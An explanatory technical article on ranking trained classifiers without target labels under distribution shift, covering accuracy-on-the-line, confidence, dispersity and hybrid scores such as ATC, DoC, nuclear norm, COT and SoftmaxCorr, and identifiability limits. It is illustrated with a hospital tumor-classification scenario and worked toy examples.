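# Label-free proxies for ranking models under distribution shift

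## Choosing among models when the target data has no labels

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. Developers usually measure its accuracy on labeled examples kept out of training to predict how well it will do in use. This prediction is reliable when the new data come from the same distribution as the training data, but often they come from a different one, such as pictures from a new camera or patients from another region. Researchers call this distribution shift, and it can make a model much less accurate. Measuring the drop requires new labels, and producing them takes experts time. Someone with several trained models and only unlabeled new data therefore has to choose among them using a proxy, such as how high the models' output probabilities are or how often the models agree with one another.

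### A hospital with forty-five classifiers

Suppose a hospital wants software that finds tumor tissue in lymph-node slides. It has 45 trained classifiers to choose from and labeled slides from other hospitals, but no pathologist has labeled its own slides. This example is based on Camelyon17, a dataset in *WILDS* (2020), which is a collection of benchmarks for shifts that arise in practice. Camelyon17 consists of small image patches from slides at five hospitals, and the task is to tell whether a patch contains tumor. The test patches come from hospitals that are absent from the training set. Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, ranked 45 Camelyon17 classifiers that differ in architecture and random seed.

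The labeled slides from the other hospitals are the source data, which many papers call in-distribution data. The hospital's own slides are the target data, or out-of-distribution data. The 45 classifiers are the candidate pool. Each has a source accuracy, which the hospital can measure on held-out labeled source slides, and a target accuracy, which it cannot know when it chooses. A label-free proxy is a number computed without target labels and used in place of target accuracy.

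### Kinds of shift

A distribution shift is any difference between the source data and the target data in the joint distribution P(X, Y) of inputs X and labels Y.

In a covariate shift, P(X) changes while P(Y | X) stays the same. The hospital's case seems to be largely a covariate shift. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori et al., 2021) attributes most of the difference between the Camelyon17 hospitals to staining and imaging protocols, so the slides look different but what counts as tumor tissue stays the same.

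In a label shift, P(Y) changes while the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. For example, a cancer center that takes referrals will find tumors in a larger share of its slides than a general hospital. Camelyon17 doesn't include label shift because its training and test patches are balanced between the two classes.

In a subpopulation shift, a group that was rare in the source data makes up much or all of the target data. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of CelebA, a portrait dataset where the task is to recognize blond hair. Most of the blond people in the training photos are women, but the target set consists of blond men. Models trained in the ordinary way tend to classify these men as not blond, and with high confidence, so a confidence-based proxy will count these errors as correct predictions.

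The relation P(Y | X) can also change, which is called concept shift, and real datasets often mix several kinds of shift. Shifts can be natural, arising in newly collected data, or synthetic, created by altering existing data, for example with blur or noise.

### Source accuracy as the default

The simplest way to choose is to take the classifier with the highest source accuracy, but this isn't guaranteed to work. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) argues that model selection is hard enough that a training method for shifted data is incomplete without a rule for it. Classical bounds limit the gap between source and target accuracy by a distance between the two distributions, and when that distance is large, they allow almost any ordering of the models by target accuracy.

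In practice, source accuracy has been a much better guide to target accuracy than those bounds suggest. Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbor methods to large neural networks, and plotted each model's source accuracy against its target accuracy. On many shifts the points fell close to a straight line, a pattern now known as accuracy-on-the-line. Both axes use the probit transform Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. It maps an accuracy of 50% to 0, 84% to about 1 and 97.7% to about 2, which stretches the scale near the top.

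For 219 models on ImageNet-V2, a test set made by repeating the procedure used to create ImageNet, the straight line accounted for 99.6% of the variance (R² = 0.996). For 162 models on satellite images from later years than the training images, R² was 0.984. Changing the hyperparameters, training time or amount of training data moved models along the line but not off it. The line is generally not the diagonal, since most models lose accuracy under shift, but this doesn't affect the choice among models because any rising line preserves their order.

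A small mathematical model, also from Miller and colleagues, shows how such a line can arise. Let the label y be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let the inputs of each class scatter around the point yμ with variance σ² in each of d dimensions. A linear classifier with weight vector θ then has accuracy Φ(θ·μ / σ‖θ‖), so the probit of its source accuracy is θ·μ / σ‖θ‖. Now let the shift replace μ by αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction of length one, and σ by γσ. The probit of the target accuracy becomes

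(α/γ) · (θ·μ / σ‖θ‖) + (β/γσ) · (θ·Δ / ‖θ‖).

In high dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any θ fixed beforehand, so the second term shrinks like 1/√d. All linear classifiers then fall near one line with slope α/γ.

The argument fails if θ carries information about Δ, as it might after pretraining on other data, or if the shift changes the shape of the noise. An experiment by Miller and colleagues on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, is consistent with the second condition. The line had an R² of only 0.44 when they added noise of equal strength in every direction, but 0.93 when the noise had the same covariance as the images.

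### Where the line disappears

Camelyon17 is one of the shifts where source and target accuracy don't follow a clear line. Miller and colleagues found that classifiers with 95% source accuracy ranged from about 50% (chance) to 95% accuracy on the new hospital. The spread remained after they averaged each model over ten training runs. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) reports an R² of 0.263 for this dataset and 0.999 for CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected test set for CIFAR-10. So the hospital in the example could pick a classifier that was highly accurate elsewhere but performs no better than chance on its own data.

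Source accuracy also fails in less dramatic ways. On iWildCam, a dataset of animal photos from camera traps, the line relating source accuracy to target accuracy is different for pretrained models and models trained from scratch, so in a pool that mixes the two, a model with lower source accuracy may have higher target accuracy. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) deals with data pooled from several sources, where the frequency of each label within a source changes between training and use. Across five training runs, accuracy on the worst-served group in the source data did not correlate strongly with accuracy on the worst-served group in the target data.

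The line can also slope downward. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) traces one such reversal to noisy labels combined with shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the source data but not reliably in the target data. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that a line that rises over a whole target set can hide large subsets where it slopes downward. Rising lines may be common in the literature partly because of the benchmarks used. According to *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, most leading benchmarks lack harmful changes in shortcuts.

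Directly checking whether models' source and target accuracies fall on a line requires target labels. Baek and colleagues propose inferring this from agreement between models instead.

### What a proxy has to beat

A proxy is useful only where it ranks the candidate models better than source accuracy does. There is hardly any room for improvement on ImageNet-V2, where plotting target accuracy against source accuracy gives a nearly perfect line. This makes the rank correlation of 0.994 (1 is a perfect ordering) that Deng and colleagues report there for average thresholded confidence (ATC) less impressive. ATC is the share of target inputs on which a model's highest class probability exceeds a threshold fixed on source data. Neither their main comparison of twelve proxies nor the comparison of ten in *ODP-Bench* has a column for source accuracy, so readers have to find that baseline elsewhere.

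In *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) compared source accuracy with other proxies for ranking 48 models on PACS. This dataset shows seven kinds of object as photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and each style was held out in turn as the target. Source accuracy reached a rank correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.72 for an agreement method and 0.58 for ATC. Sharpness, which measures how much the training loss rises when the weights change slightly, reached only 0.14. The only scores that did better than source accuracy were based on circuits, the parts of a network that produce its predictions for each class, and the paper's own circuit score reached 0.88. These results come from one pool of models, and source accuracy beat agreement by only 0.01. With other models on PACS, Yu and colleagues obtained 0.909 for agreement.

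### Estimating accuracy and ordering models

The literature on these proxies mixes two tasks, which Deng and colleagues separate. Dataset-centric evaluation estimates one fixed model's accuracy on each of many unlabeled datasets. Model-centric evaluation, which is what the hospital needs, ranks many models on one unlabeled dataset.

A proxy can estimate each model's accuracy well and still rank the models badly. If one model's average confidence is lower on a new dataset, the new data are probably harder, but two models may differ in confidence merely because of their architecture or training. Yu and colleagues point out that some earlier studies computed correlations only among models of a single architecture, and mostly got values above 0.95. In practice, the models to choose from usually have several different architectures.

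Source accuracy is also a stronger baseline when ranking many models than when comparing one model across many datasets. With one model, source accuracy is the same for every dataset, so it cannot rank them, and any informative signal does better.

Ranking models is in one respect easier than estimating their accuracy, because the score used to rank them does not have to approximate accuracy. Talks, Marchesini and colleagues (2025) rely on this in *Unsupervised Source-Free Ranking of Biomedical Segmentation Models Under Distribution Shift* to rank models that outline cells and other structures in medical images. They also note that the fields working on these problems use different terms and rarely cite one another, which may be why the two tasks are so often confused.

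### Yardsticks

Researchers usually judge accuracy estimates by mean absolute error, the average gap in percentage points between predicted and true accuracy. This is a poor measure of how useful a proxy is for choosing among models. A proxy that overstates every model's accuracy by 20 points has a large error but still ranks the models perfectly. If a proxy instead gives every model the same middling value, its error can be small even though it can't rank them.

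For ordering, most studies report Spearman's coefficient. Rank the n candidates once by the proxy and once by target accuracy, and let dᵢ be the difference between the two ranks of candidate i. Without ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1)).

The Spearman coefficient is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when they are opposite. Yu and colleagues prefer it to R², which ignores direction and can be inflated by a few outliers. In one of their examples, where the target was the paintings in PACS, a proxy had an R² of 0.881 but a Spearman coefficient of −0.911, so it ranked the models in nearly reverse order.

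Kendall's coefficient is the share of model pairs that appear in the same order in both rankings, minus the share that appear in opposite orders. The weighted form counts pairs near the top more heavily, which suits someone who wants the best model and does not care how the worst ones are ordered.

Selection regret is the target accuracy lost by choosing the candidate with the highest proxy score instead of the most accurate one. Suppose classifiers A, B, C, D and E have target accuracies of 92, 90, 85, 70 and 55%. Proxy P ranks them C, A, B, D, E, and proxy Q ranks them A, B, E, C, D. Both rankings have a Spearman coefficient of 0.7 and an unweighted Kendall coefficient of 0.6 with the true ranking. But P selects C, which gives a regret of seven percentage points, while Q selects A and has no regret.

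If the hospital can label enough slides to test a few finalists, the best model's rank under the proxy matters more. When Banerjee and colleagues used the cartoons in PACS as the target, the best model ranked 5th by their circuit score, 7th by source accuracy, and 18th by ATC.

### What each proxy requires

*A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) sorts evaluation methods by whether the test data are labeled, unlabeled or unavailable. For someone choosing a model, it is more practical to divide the methods more finely, by the inputs each one needs.

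| Required inputs | Proxies | What they measure |
|---|---|---|
| One model's predictions on target data | Average confidence, dispersity, consistency under augmentation | How high the top class probabilities are; how evenly predictions spread over the classes; whether predictions survive small changes to the input |
| Target predictions and labeled source data | ATC, difference of confidences (DoC) | Confidence on target data, set against accuracy and confidence on source data |
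| Target predictions from several models | Agreement | How often two models predict the same class |
| Source and target inputs, and the model's internal features | Domain discrepancy | How far apart the two datasets lie in feature space |
| Model weights and source data | Sharpness | How much the training loss rises when the weights change slightly |
| Several labeled training domains | Invariance penalties | Whether a predictor behaves alike in every domain |
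| Labeled source data only | Source accuracy, calibration | How often the model is right; whether its confidence matches that rate |

These requirements rule out many proxies regardless of how well they rank models. Talks and colleagues consider a user who downloads models from a public repository such as Hugging Face, which hosts more than 2.7 million. This user often lacks the source data, which rules out ATC and DoC, and may have access to a model only through an interface that returns predictions, which rules out sharpness. If the interface returns class names without probabilities, the user can't compute confidence either, but can still measure agreement and consistency under small changes to the input.

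Proxies that use no target data, such as sharpness and source accuracy, also rank the pool the same way for every target. If classifier A beats classifier B at one new hospital and loses to it at another, these proxies will misrank the two classifiers at one of the hospitals. A proxy computed on target inputs can at least change its ranking between hospitals.

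## How confidence and dispersity scores are computed

The scores in this section condense a classifier's outputs on the unlabeled target data into a single number. For each input, the classifier first computes one number per class, the logit. The softmax function then turns the k logits z₁, …, zₖ into probabilities:

pⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / Σₗ exp(zₗ).

The prediction matrix P has one row for each of the n target inputs. Its entry Pᵢⱼ is the predicted probability of class j for input i, and each row sums to one.

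Suppose two models, A and B, classify four unlabeled images as cats or dogs. A's predicted probabilities of "cat" are 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2, and B's are 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.96. So A predicts two cats and two dogs, while B predicts four cats.

Deng and colleagues divide the scores into three groups. Confidence scores measure how certain each prediction is, dispersity scores measure how evenly the predictions are spread over the classes, and hybrid scores measure both.

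### Confidence scores

Average confidence is the mean of the highest probability in each row:

(1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ Pᵢⱼ.

A's highest probabilities are 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8, which average 0.875. B's average is 0.975, so B ranks first.

Calibration is the reason to expect average confidence to track accuracy. A perfectly calibrated model is right on 80% of the inputs for which its confidence is 0.8, and likewise at every other confidence level, so its average confidence equals its accuracy. Real networks are often overconfident. *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (Guillory, Shankar and colleagues, 2021) found that average confidence overestimated accuracy on shifted versions of ImageNet. This wouldn't affect a ranking if every model were equally overconfident, but a model that is more overconfident than the others moves up without being more accurate.

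Negative entropy uses the whole row instead of its highest entry. The entropy of a row p is

H(p) = −Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ,

which is zero when one class has all the probability and log k when all classes have equal probability. The score is −(1/n) Σᵢ H(Pᵢ), so higher values mean more certain predictions. With natural logarithms, A gets −0.37 and B gets −0.11, and B ranks first again. When there are only two classes, the highest probability in a row determines its entropy. With three or more, entropy adds information: the rows (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) have the same confidence but entropies of 0.67 and 0.95.

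Energy comes from the logits, before the softmax:

E(x) = −T log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T),

where T is a positive constant. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed it for detecting inputs unlike the training data. Training lowers the energy of the training examples, so unfamiliar inputs tend to have higher energy. In one of their examples, a network trained on CIFAR-10 had a confidence of 1.0 on a CIFAR-10 image and 0.99 on a picture of a house number, which belongs to none of its classes. The energies were further apart, at −11.19 and −7.11.

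Peng, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Energy-Based Automated Model Evaluation*, average the energy over a whole test set. When they added increasingly thick artificial fog to CIFAR-10 images, accuracy fell and average energy rose, so low average energy should indicate high accuracy. Deng and colleagues use the same formula but list it as positively correlated with accuracy, so the sign of any correlation reported for this score is worth checking.

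Energy has a drawback for comparing models. Adding 10 to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged but lowers the energy by 10. With T = 1, the logits (2.2, 0) and (12.2, 10) both give a cat probability of 0.9, yet their energies are −2.3 and −12.3. The usual training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it doesn't fix the overall level of the logits, and two models with identical prediction matrices can have very different energies. This matters less when comparing one model's energy across datasets. Peng and colleagues also propose meta-distribution energy,

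−(1/n) Σᵢ log [exp(Eᵢ) / Σₗ exp(Eₗ)],

where Eᵢ is the energy of input i. Here a constant added to every energy cancels out, and the score depends only on how much the energies vary between inputs.

MaNo, another score in Deng and colleagues' comparison, also starts from the logits. It normalizes each input's logits to sum to one, using softmax or, when the predictions are close to uniform, a version that replaces exp(z) with 1 + z + z²/2. The score is the fourth root of the mean fourth power of all the normalized values, which is higher when each input's values concentrate on one class.

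### Source accuracy inside ATC and DoC

The remaining two confidence scores, average thresholded confidence (ATC) and difference of confidences (DoC), also use labeled source data. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, introduced ATC. For each model, they choose a threshold t so that the share of source inputs with confidence above t equals the model's source accuracy. ATC is then the share of target inputs above the same threshold:

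ATC = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[maxⱼ Pᵢⱼ > t],

where 1[·] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If a model is right on 90% of the source data, for instance, t is the value that 90% of its source confidences exceed. The inputs above the threshold don't have to be the ones the model gets right, since only the totals need to match. Garg and colleagues also tried negative entropy in place of the highest probability. Their own formula counts the inputs below the threshold, which gives an estimate of error instead of accuracy.

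Suppose the thresholds are 0.85 for A and 0.95 for B. Three of A's four confidences exceed 0.85, so its ATC is 0.75. All four of B's exceed 0.95, so its ATC is 1.00 and B ranks first.

DoC corrects average confidence for each model's overconfidence on the source data. Let a be a model's source accuracy, and let c_S and c_T be its average confidence on source and target data. Then

DoC = a − (c_S − c_T) = c_T − (c_S − a).

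In the second form, c_S − a is the model's overconfidence on source data. Subtracting it from c_T gives the exact target accuracy if the model is equally overconfident on both datasets. Guillory and colleagues used "DoC" for the difference c_S − c_T alone, but later papers use it for the whole estimate.

DoC and ATC both include source accuracy, a. DoC equals a − f, where f is the fall in average confidence from source to target. ATC equals a − g, where g is the fall in the share of inputs above the confidence threshold, because the threshold is set so that this share equals a on source data. If the target data are like the source data, f and g are zero and both scores equal source accuracy. If f is the same for every model, DoC ranks the models by source accuracy, and ATC does the same if g is the same for every model.

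DoC therefore reverses the source-accuracy order of two models only if their falls in confidence differ by more than their source accuracies do. Suppose model A has a source accuracy of 0.92 and model B has 0.90. A's average confidence falls from 0.93 on source data to 0.875 on the shifted data, and B's falls from 0.98 to 0.975. A's DoC score is 0.92 − 0.055 = 0.865, and B's is 0.90 − 0.005 = 0.895. B ranks above A because its confidence fell by five points less, which is more than A's two-point lead in source accuracy.

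This explains much of ATC's near-perfect ranking on ImageNet-V2, where source accuracy is already an excellent guide. The falls g and f are the only information ATC and DoC use beyond source accuracy, so they alone determine the order of Camelyon17 classifiers with the same source accuracy.

Average confidence can also account for source accuracy through temperature scaling, which divides all of a model's logits by a constant. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) describes temperature scaling, DoC and ATC as three versions of one procedure, which fits a single parameter per model so that the estimated accuracy on source data matches the measured accuracy. After such scaling, c_S equals a, so average confidence and DoC are equal.

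### Dispersity scores

Class entropy is the entropy of the average row:

H(p̄), with p̄ = (1/n) Σᵢ Pᵢ.

A's average row is (0.525, 0.475), which has an entropy of about 0.69, close to the maximum of log 2. B's is (0.975, 0.025), with an entropy of about 0.12. So A ranks first by dispersity, the reverse of the confidence ranking.

Deng, Suh and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence and Dispersity Speak*, argue that uneven predictions are a sign that a model is failing under shift. The model's internal features for many target inputs can fall into a few clusters, and the model then assigns most inputs to a few classes. For each of four models, the evenness of predictions had a rank correlation above 0.95 with accuracy across corrupted versions of ImageNet.

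A counting argument supports the same idea. If half of the images show dogs, a model that predicts only cats must be wrong on at least half of the images, however confident it is. In general, the distance between the predicted and true class shares is a lower bound on the error rate. Lu, Qin and colleagues (2023) call this distance pseudo-label shift in *Characterizing Out-of-Distribution Error via Optimal Transport*. They found that average confidence became a worse estimate of accuracy as the distance grew.

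Class transport distance is the smallest share of predictions that would have to change class for the predicted classes to match a reference distribution. With a reference of half cats and half dogs, the distance is 0 for A and 0.5 for B. Unlike class entropy, it uses only the top class in each row. This matters for a model that gives both classes a probability of 0.5 on every image. Its class entropy is as high as possible, even though its outputs don't distinguish one image from another. Hybrid scores that include confidence avoid rewarding such a model.

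### Hybrid scores

Information maximization subtracts the average entropy of the rows from the entropy of the average row:

IM = H(p̄) − (1/n) Σᵢ H(Pᵢ).

This score is high when individual predictions are certain but differ from one another, and zero when every row is the same. A gets 0.69 − 0.37 = 0.32. B gets about 0.003 because its four rows are nearly identical.

The nuclear norm ‖P‖* is the sum of the singular values of the prediction matrix, which are the square roots of the eigenvalues of PᵀP. Cui, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Discriminability and Diversity*, proposed maximizing it when training on unlabeled data, because training for certainty alone tends to push ambiguous examples into the most common classes. Their argument for why it captures both properties uses two other quantities. The first is the Frobenius norm ‖P‖_F, the square root of the sum of all squared entries.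 It reaches its maximum of √n when every row puts all its probability on one class. The second is the rank of P, the number of linearly independent rows, which roughly equals the number of predicted classes when the rows are nearly certain. The nuclear norm is a convex approximation of the rank, and it satisfies

‖P‖* ≤ √D · ‖P‖_F ≤ √(D · n), with D = min(n, k).

The second inequality becomes an equality when every row is a certain prediction. The first becomes an equality when the singular values are equal, which, if every prediction is certain, means that each class is predicted equally often. Deng and colleagues divide the nuclear norm by the upper bound √(D · n), which reduces the effect of test set size and makes the maximum score 1.

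In the example, the matrix PᵀP for A has 1.67 and 1.47 on its diagonal and 0.43 off it, which gives singular values of 1.42 and 1.06 for P. For B, the diagonal entries are 3.803 and 0.003, the off-diagonal entries are 0.097, and the singular values are 1.95 and 0.02. The singular values sum to 2.48 for A and 1.97 for B. Dividing by √8, or 2.83, gives a normalized nuclear norm of about 0.88 for A and 0.70 for B. B's rows are more confident, but they point in nearly the same direction, so the second singular value adds almost nothing to the sum.

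Confidence optimal transport (COT), from Lu and colleagues, uses the counting argument to estimate the error rate. It assigns a label to every target input so that the labels as a whole follow a reference distribution. Assigning label j to input i carries a penalty of 1 − Pᵢⱼ, the probability that the model gives to the other classes. The COT estimate is the lowest average penalty of any such assignment.

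The reference is two cats and two dogs. A's predictions already match it, and their costs of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 average 0.125. For B, two images must be labeled dog. Choosing the last two, at costs of 0.97 and 0.96, gives the lowest average, 0.49. COT therefore estimates an accuracy of 87.5% for A and 51% for B.

If each input could take its most probable label, the average cost would be one minus average confidence. COT also constrains the label shares, so its estimated error is never below that value. Lu and colleagues prove, without assuming calibration, that the estimated error is at least half the pseudo-label shift if the true target labels follow the reference distribution. They use the class shares of the source data as the reference, whereas Deng and colleagues use equal shares. A variant, COTT, applies a learned threshold to the individual costs because a few very large costs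 can distort their average.

*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) applies a similar transport score to radar detection, using the training labels as the reference. Most of its estimates were within 0.1 of the true error rate, and they were less sensitive to shifts in the predicted classes than average confidence was.

The last hybrid score is SoftmaxCorr, which Tu, Deng and colleagues (2024) introduced in *What Does Softmax Probability Tell Us about Classifiers Ranking Across Diverse Test Conditions?* It starts from the k × k matrix

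C = PᵀP / n,

whose entries add up to one. The diagonal entries are large when the model predicts classes with certainty, and the off-diagonal entries are large when it splits probability between two classes. The score is the cosine similarity between C and a diagonal matrix R that holds the expected share of each class:

SoftmaxCorr = Σᵢⱼ CᵢⱼRᵢⱼ / (‖C‖_F · ‖R‖_F).

SoftmaxCorr equals 1 when the model assigns all its probability to one class for every input and predicts the classes in the expected shares. If the expected shares are equal, A scores 0.96 and B scores 0.71. Tu and colleagues estimate the shares by averaging the predictions of a large vision-language model, which classifies images by matching them to text and needs no training on the task. SoftmaxCorr therefore requires a second model that works reasonably well on the target images.

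### The class-balance assumption

Suppose the four images show a cat, a cat, a dog and a dog. A is right on all four and B on two, so the dispersity and hybrid scores ranked the better model higher and the confidence scores did not. The dispersity and hybrid scores were right because the classes were balanced. If all four images instead show cats, A is right on two and B on all four, so the confidence scores ranked the better model higher. The prediction matrices are the same in both cases, so no score computed from them alone could have ranked the better model higher both times.

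For a model that is certain about every input, this preference for balance has a simple form. Let qⱼ be the share of inputs that the model assigns to class j. If there are at least as many inputs as classes, the normalized nuclear norm equals

(√q₁ + … + √qₖ) / √k,

which is highest when all the shares are equal. Suppose the hospital looking for a tumor classifier has slides on which 10% of the patches contain tumor. A perfect and fully certain classifier gets a normalized nuclear norm of 0.89 and a class entropy of 0.33. Another classifier that labels half of the patches as tumor, also with full certainty, must be wrong on at least 40% of them. Yet it gets the highest possible values on both scores, 1.00 and 0.69.

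In their 2023 paper, Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the nuclear norm implicitly assumes no strong class imbalance. In their later comparison, they describe it as making no assumption about class shares, which is hard to reconcile with the formula above. But the nuclear norm penalizes imbalance less than class entropy does. For the perfect tumor classifier, the nuclear norm is 11% below its maximum, while class entropy is 53% below.

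This difference may help explain what Deng and colleagues found when they made the class sizes in corrupted ImageNet test sets increasingly unequal. They measured how well each score tracked a single model's accuracy across the test sets. Class entropy tracked it poorly at every level of imbalance. The hybrid scores remained reliable as long as the rarest class had at least 0.4 times as many images as the most common one, while average confidence and DoC remained reliable at every level tested. Imbalance can also disrupt the ranking of different models, since a better model's predictions come closer to the true, uneven class shares and so become less dispersed. On iWildCam, whose 182 animal classes are very unevenly represented, class entropy had a rank correlation of −0.415 with model performance, compared with 0.876 for the nuclear norm.

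COT and SoftmaxCorr can use unequal class shares if the user knows them. In the cat and dog example, changing the reference from equal shares to all cats is enough to reverse both rankings:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy if the images show two cats and two dogs | 100% | 50% |
| COT's accuracy estimate, equal shares | 87.5% | 51% |
| SoftmaxCorr, equal shares | 0.96 | 0.71 |
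| True accuracy if the images show four cats | 50% | 100% |
| COT's accuracy estimate, all cats | 52.5% | 97.5% |
| SoftmaxCorr, all cats | 0.72 | 0.999 |

The right class shares are hard to find without labels. By default, COT uses the shares in the source data, which would be wrong for the hospital if half of the source patches contained tumor but only 10% of the hospital's patches did. A hospital that roughly knows its tumor rate could use that as the reference instead.

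Confidence scores don't require balanced classes, but a change in class shares can still make them inaccurate. Li and colleagues point out that models trained on imbalanced data tend to be overconfident on common classes and underconfident on rare ones. Suppose a model's confidence is 5 points too high on common-class inputs and 10 points too low on rare-class inputs. If the common class makes up 90% of the source data, the model is overconfident by 3.5 points on average. If the two classes are equally frequent in the target data, the model is underconfident by 2.5 points on average. DoC then underestimates its target accuracy by 6 points, even though the model's behavior within each class hasn't changed. An error of this size could easily change which of two models ranks higher. To reduce it, Li and colleagues fit a separate parameter for each class, which requires enough labeled source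 examples of the rare classes.

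## Theory: what unlabeled data can reveal about a ranking

The cat and dog example had two possible winners because the four images could carry different labels while the predictions stayed the same. More unlabeled images wouldn't have settled which model was better. Garg and colleagues prove a general result of this kind, which holds even with unlimited data.

### When target accuracy is identifiable

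Suppose we know the source distribution P_S(X, Y) and the distribution of target inputs P_T(X) exactly, but not P_T(Y | X), the distribution of labels given the target inputs. A quantity is identifiable if only one value of it fits what we know and assume. Garg and colleagues prove that the target accuracy of an arbitrary classifier is identifiable if and only if the assumptions about the shift leave a single possible P_T(Y | X).

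If P_T(Y | X) is known, the accuracy of any classifier can be calculated from it. If it isn't, the accuracy of some classifiers can't be determined. Suppose two versions of P_T(Y | X) fit the available information but differ on some target inputs. A classifier that predicts, on each of those inputs, a class that is less likely under the first version than under the second has a higher error under the first, and the available information can't establish which version is correct. Estimating accuracy is in this sense as hard as finding the best possible classifier, which P_T(Y | X) would also reveal.

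It follows that no method of estimating accuracy works for every shift. Each method depends on an assumption about the shift, stated or not. Garg and colleagues, for example, prove ATC consistent only for particular shifts. But the impossibility proof uses a classifier built to expose the difference between the two versions. A weaker assumption may be enough for a given classifier or pair of classifiers.

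### One set of observations, two errors

Garg and colleagues illustrate the result with a single numerical input x and two classes. Within each class, x follows a normal distribution with variance 1. Let the means be −1 for class 0 and 1 for class 1, and let the classes be equally common in the source data. The target inputs follow a mixture of the same two distributions, with 80% of the weight on the one centered at −1 and 20% on the one centered at 1.

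This target distribution has two explanations. Under label shift, class 0 has become more common and now makes up 80% of the data. Under covariate shift, inputs on the left have become more common, but each input has the same chance of belonging to class 1 as before. The two explanations imply different class probabilities for the same input. At x = 0.5, 73% of source examples belong to class 1. That share stays the same under covariate shift but falls to 40% under label shift.

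Consider three classifiers that predict class 1 whenever x exceeds a threshold:

| Threshold | Target error under covariate shift | Target error under label shift |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 29.5% | 40.5% |
| 0 | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 0.69 | 19.9% | 11.2% |

The source data and the target inputs are identical in both columns, but the best classifier is different. A proxy that correctly ranks the threshold of 0 first under covariate shift will therefore also rank it first under label shift, where that ranking is wrong.

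Garg and colleagues state that the two errors differ for every classifier, but the classifier with threshold 0 has the same error in both columns. Its accuracy is therefore known even to someone who can't tell which of the two shifts occurred. The mistake comes from a wrong sign in one term of their derivation, and the impossibility result doesn't depend on this step.

Something similar happens with real data. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that predicts which users of a music streaming service will cancel. Recorded activity can fall because users listen less, or because a faulty database join fills in zeros for users whose activity hasn't changed. The researchers simulated both causes and estimated the model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, with two methods. Importance weighting gives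 more weight to source users who resemble the target users. Optimal transport moves the source users' features toward the target distribution and keeps their labels.

When users really were less active, importance weighting's estimate of F1 was off by 0.01 on average and optimal transport's by 0.41. After the faulty join, importance weighting was off by 0.16 and optimal transport by 0.05. Assuming that F1 had not changed gave errors of 0.12 in the first case and 0.09 in the second, so the less accurate method in each case did worse than assuming no change. With both problems at once, assuming no change gave a smaller error (0.06) than either importance weighting (0.11) or optimal transport (0.36).

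Some assumptions allow inputs and labels to shift together. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2022) lets the labels and a few features change, as when cancellations rise in some states and fall in others. The distribution of the remaining features, given the label and the changed features, has to stay the same. If these distributions are linearly independent across classes, meaning that none is a weighted combination of the others, the remaining features reveal how the labels have shifted, and P_T(Y | X) is identifiable. This can't work if more than half of the features are allowed to change, so it can't settle the bell-curve example, which has only one feature.

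### What a ranking depends on

A ranking requires less information than an accuracy estimate. Let f and g be two classifiers. Wherever they predict the same class, they are both right or both wrong, so those inputs contribute equally to their accuracies. The whole difference comes from inputs where they disagree:

acc(f) − acc(g) = P(f right, g wrong) − P(f wrong, g right).

With two classes, exactly one of the models is right on each disputed input. Let d be the disagreement rate and q the share of disputed inputs on which f is right. Then f alone is right on a share dq of all inputs, g alone is right on a share d(1 − q), and

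acc(f) − acc(g) = dq − d(1 − q) = d(2q − 1).

Suppose two tumor classifiers disagree on 6% of the hospital's patches and the first is right on 60% of those. Out of 10,000 patches, they disagree on 600. The first is right on 360 of these and the second on 240, so the first is more accurate by 120 patches, or 1.2 percentage points:

0.06 × (2 × 0.6 − 1) = 0.012.

The other 9,400 patches don't affect the comparison. The models' accuracies are 97.6% and 96.4% if both are right on all of those patches, and 3.6% and 2.4% if both are wrong on all of them. The first model is better either way, and the hospital can conclude this knowing only that q is above one half.

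The hospital can measure d without labels, and d limits how much accuracy it can lose by picking the wrong model. Since q lies between 0 and 1, the gap between these two models can't exceed 6 points. When all the leading candidates rarely disagree with one another, the choice among them makes little difference to accuracy.

With more than two classes, both models can be wrong on an input where they disagree. The accuracy gap is then d(q_f − q_g), where d is the share of inputs on which the models disagree, and q_f and q_g are the shares of those inputs on which f and g are right. The gap still can't exceed d, even though q_f and q_g may add up to less than one.

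Without further assumptions, unlabeled target data do not determine the sign of the gap. Given any labeling of the target patches, swapping "tumor" and "normal" on every patch where the models disagree turns q into 1 − q and reverses the ranking, but leaves the source data, target inputs and predictions unchanged. A rule based only on these is therefore wrong for one of the two labelings, as in the cat and dog example. The disagreement rate cannot determine the ranking either, because it is the same whichever model ranks higher. Methods based on agreement need an added assumption, such as that disagreement between models equals their error.

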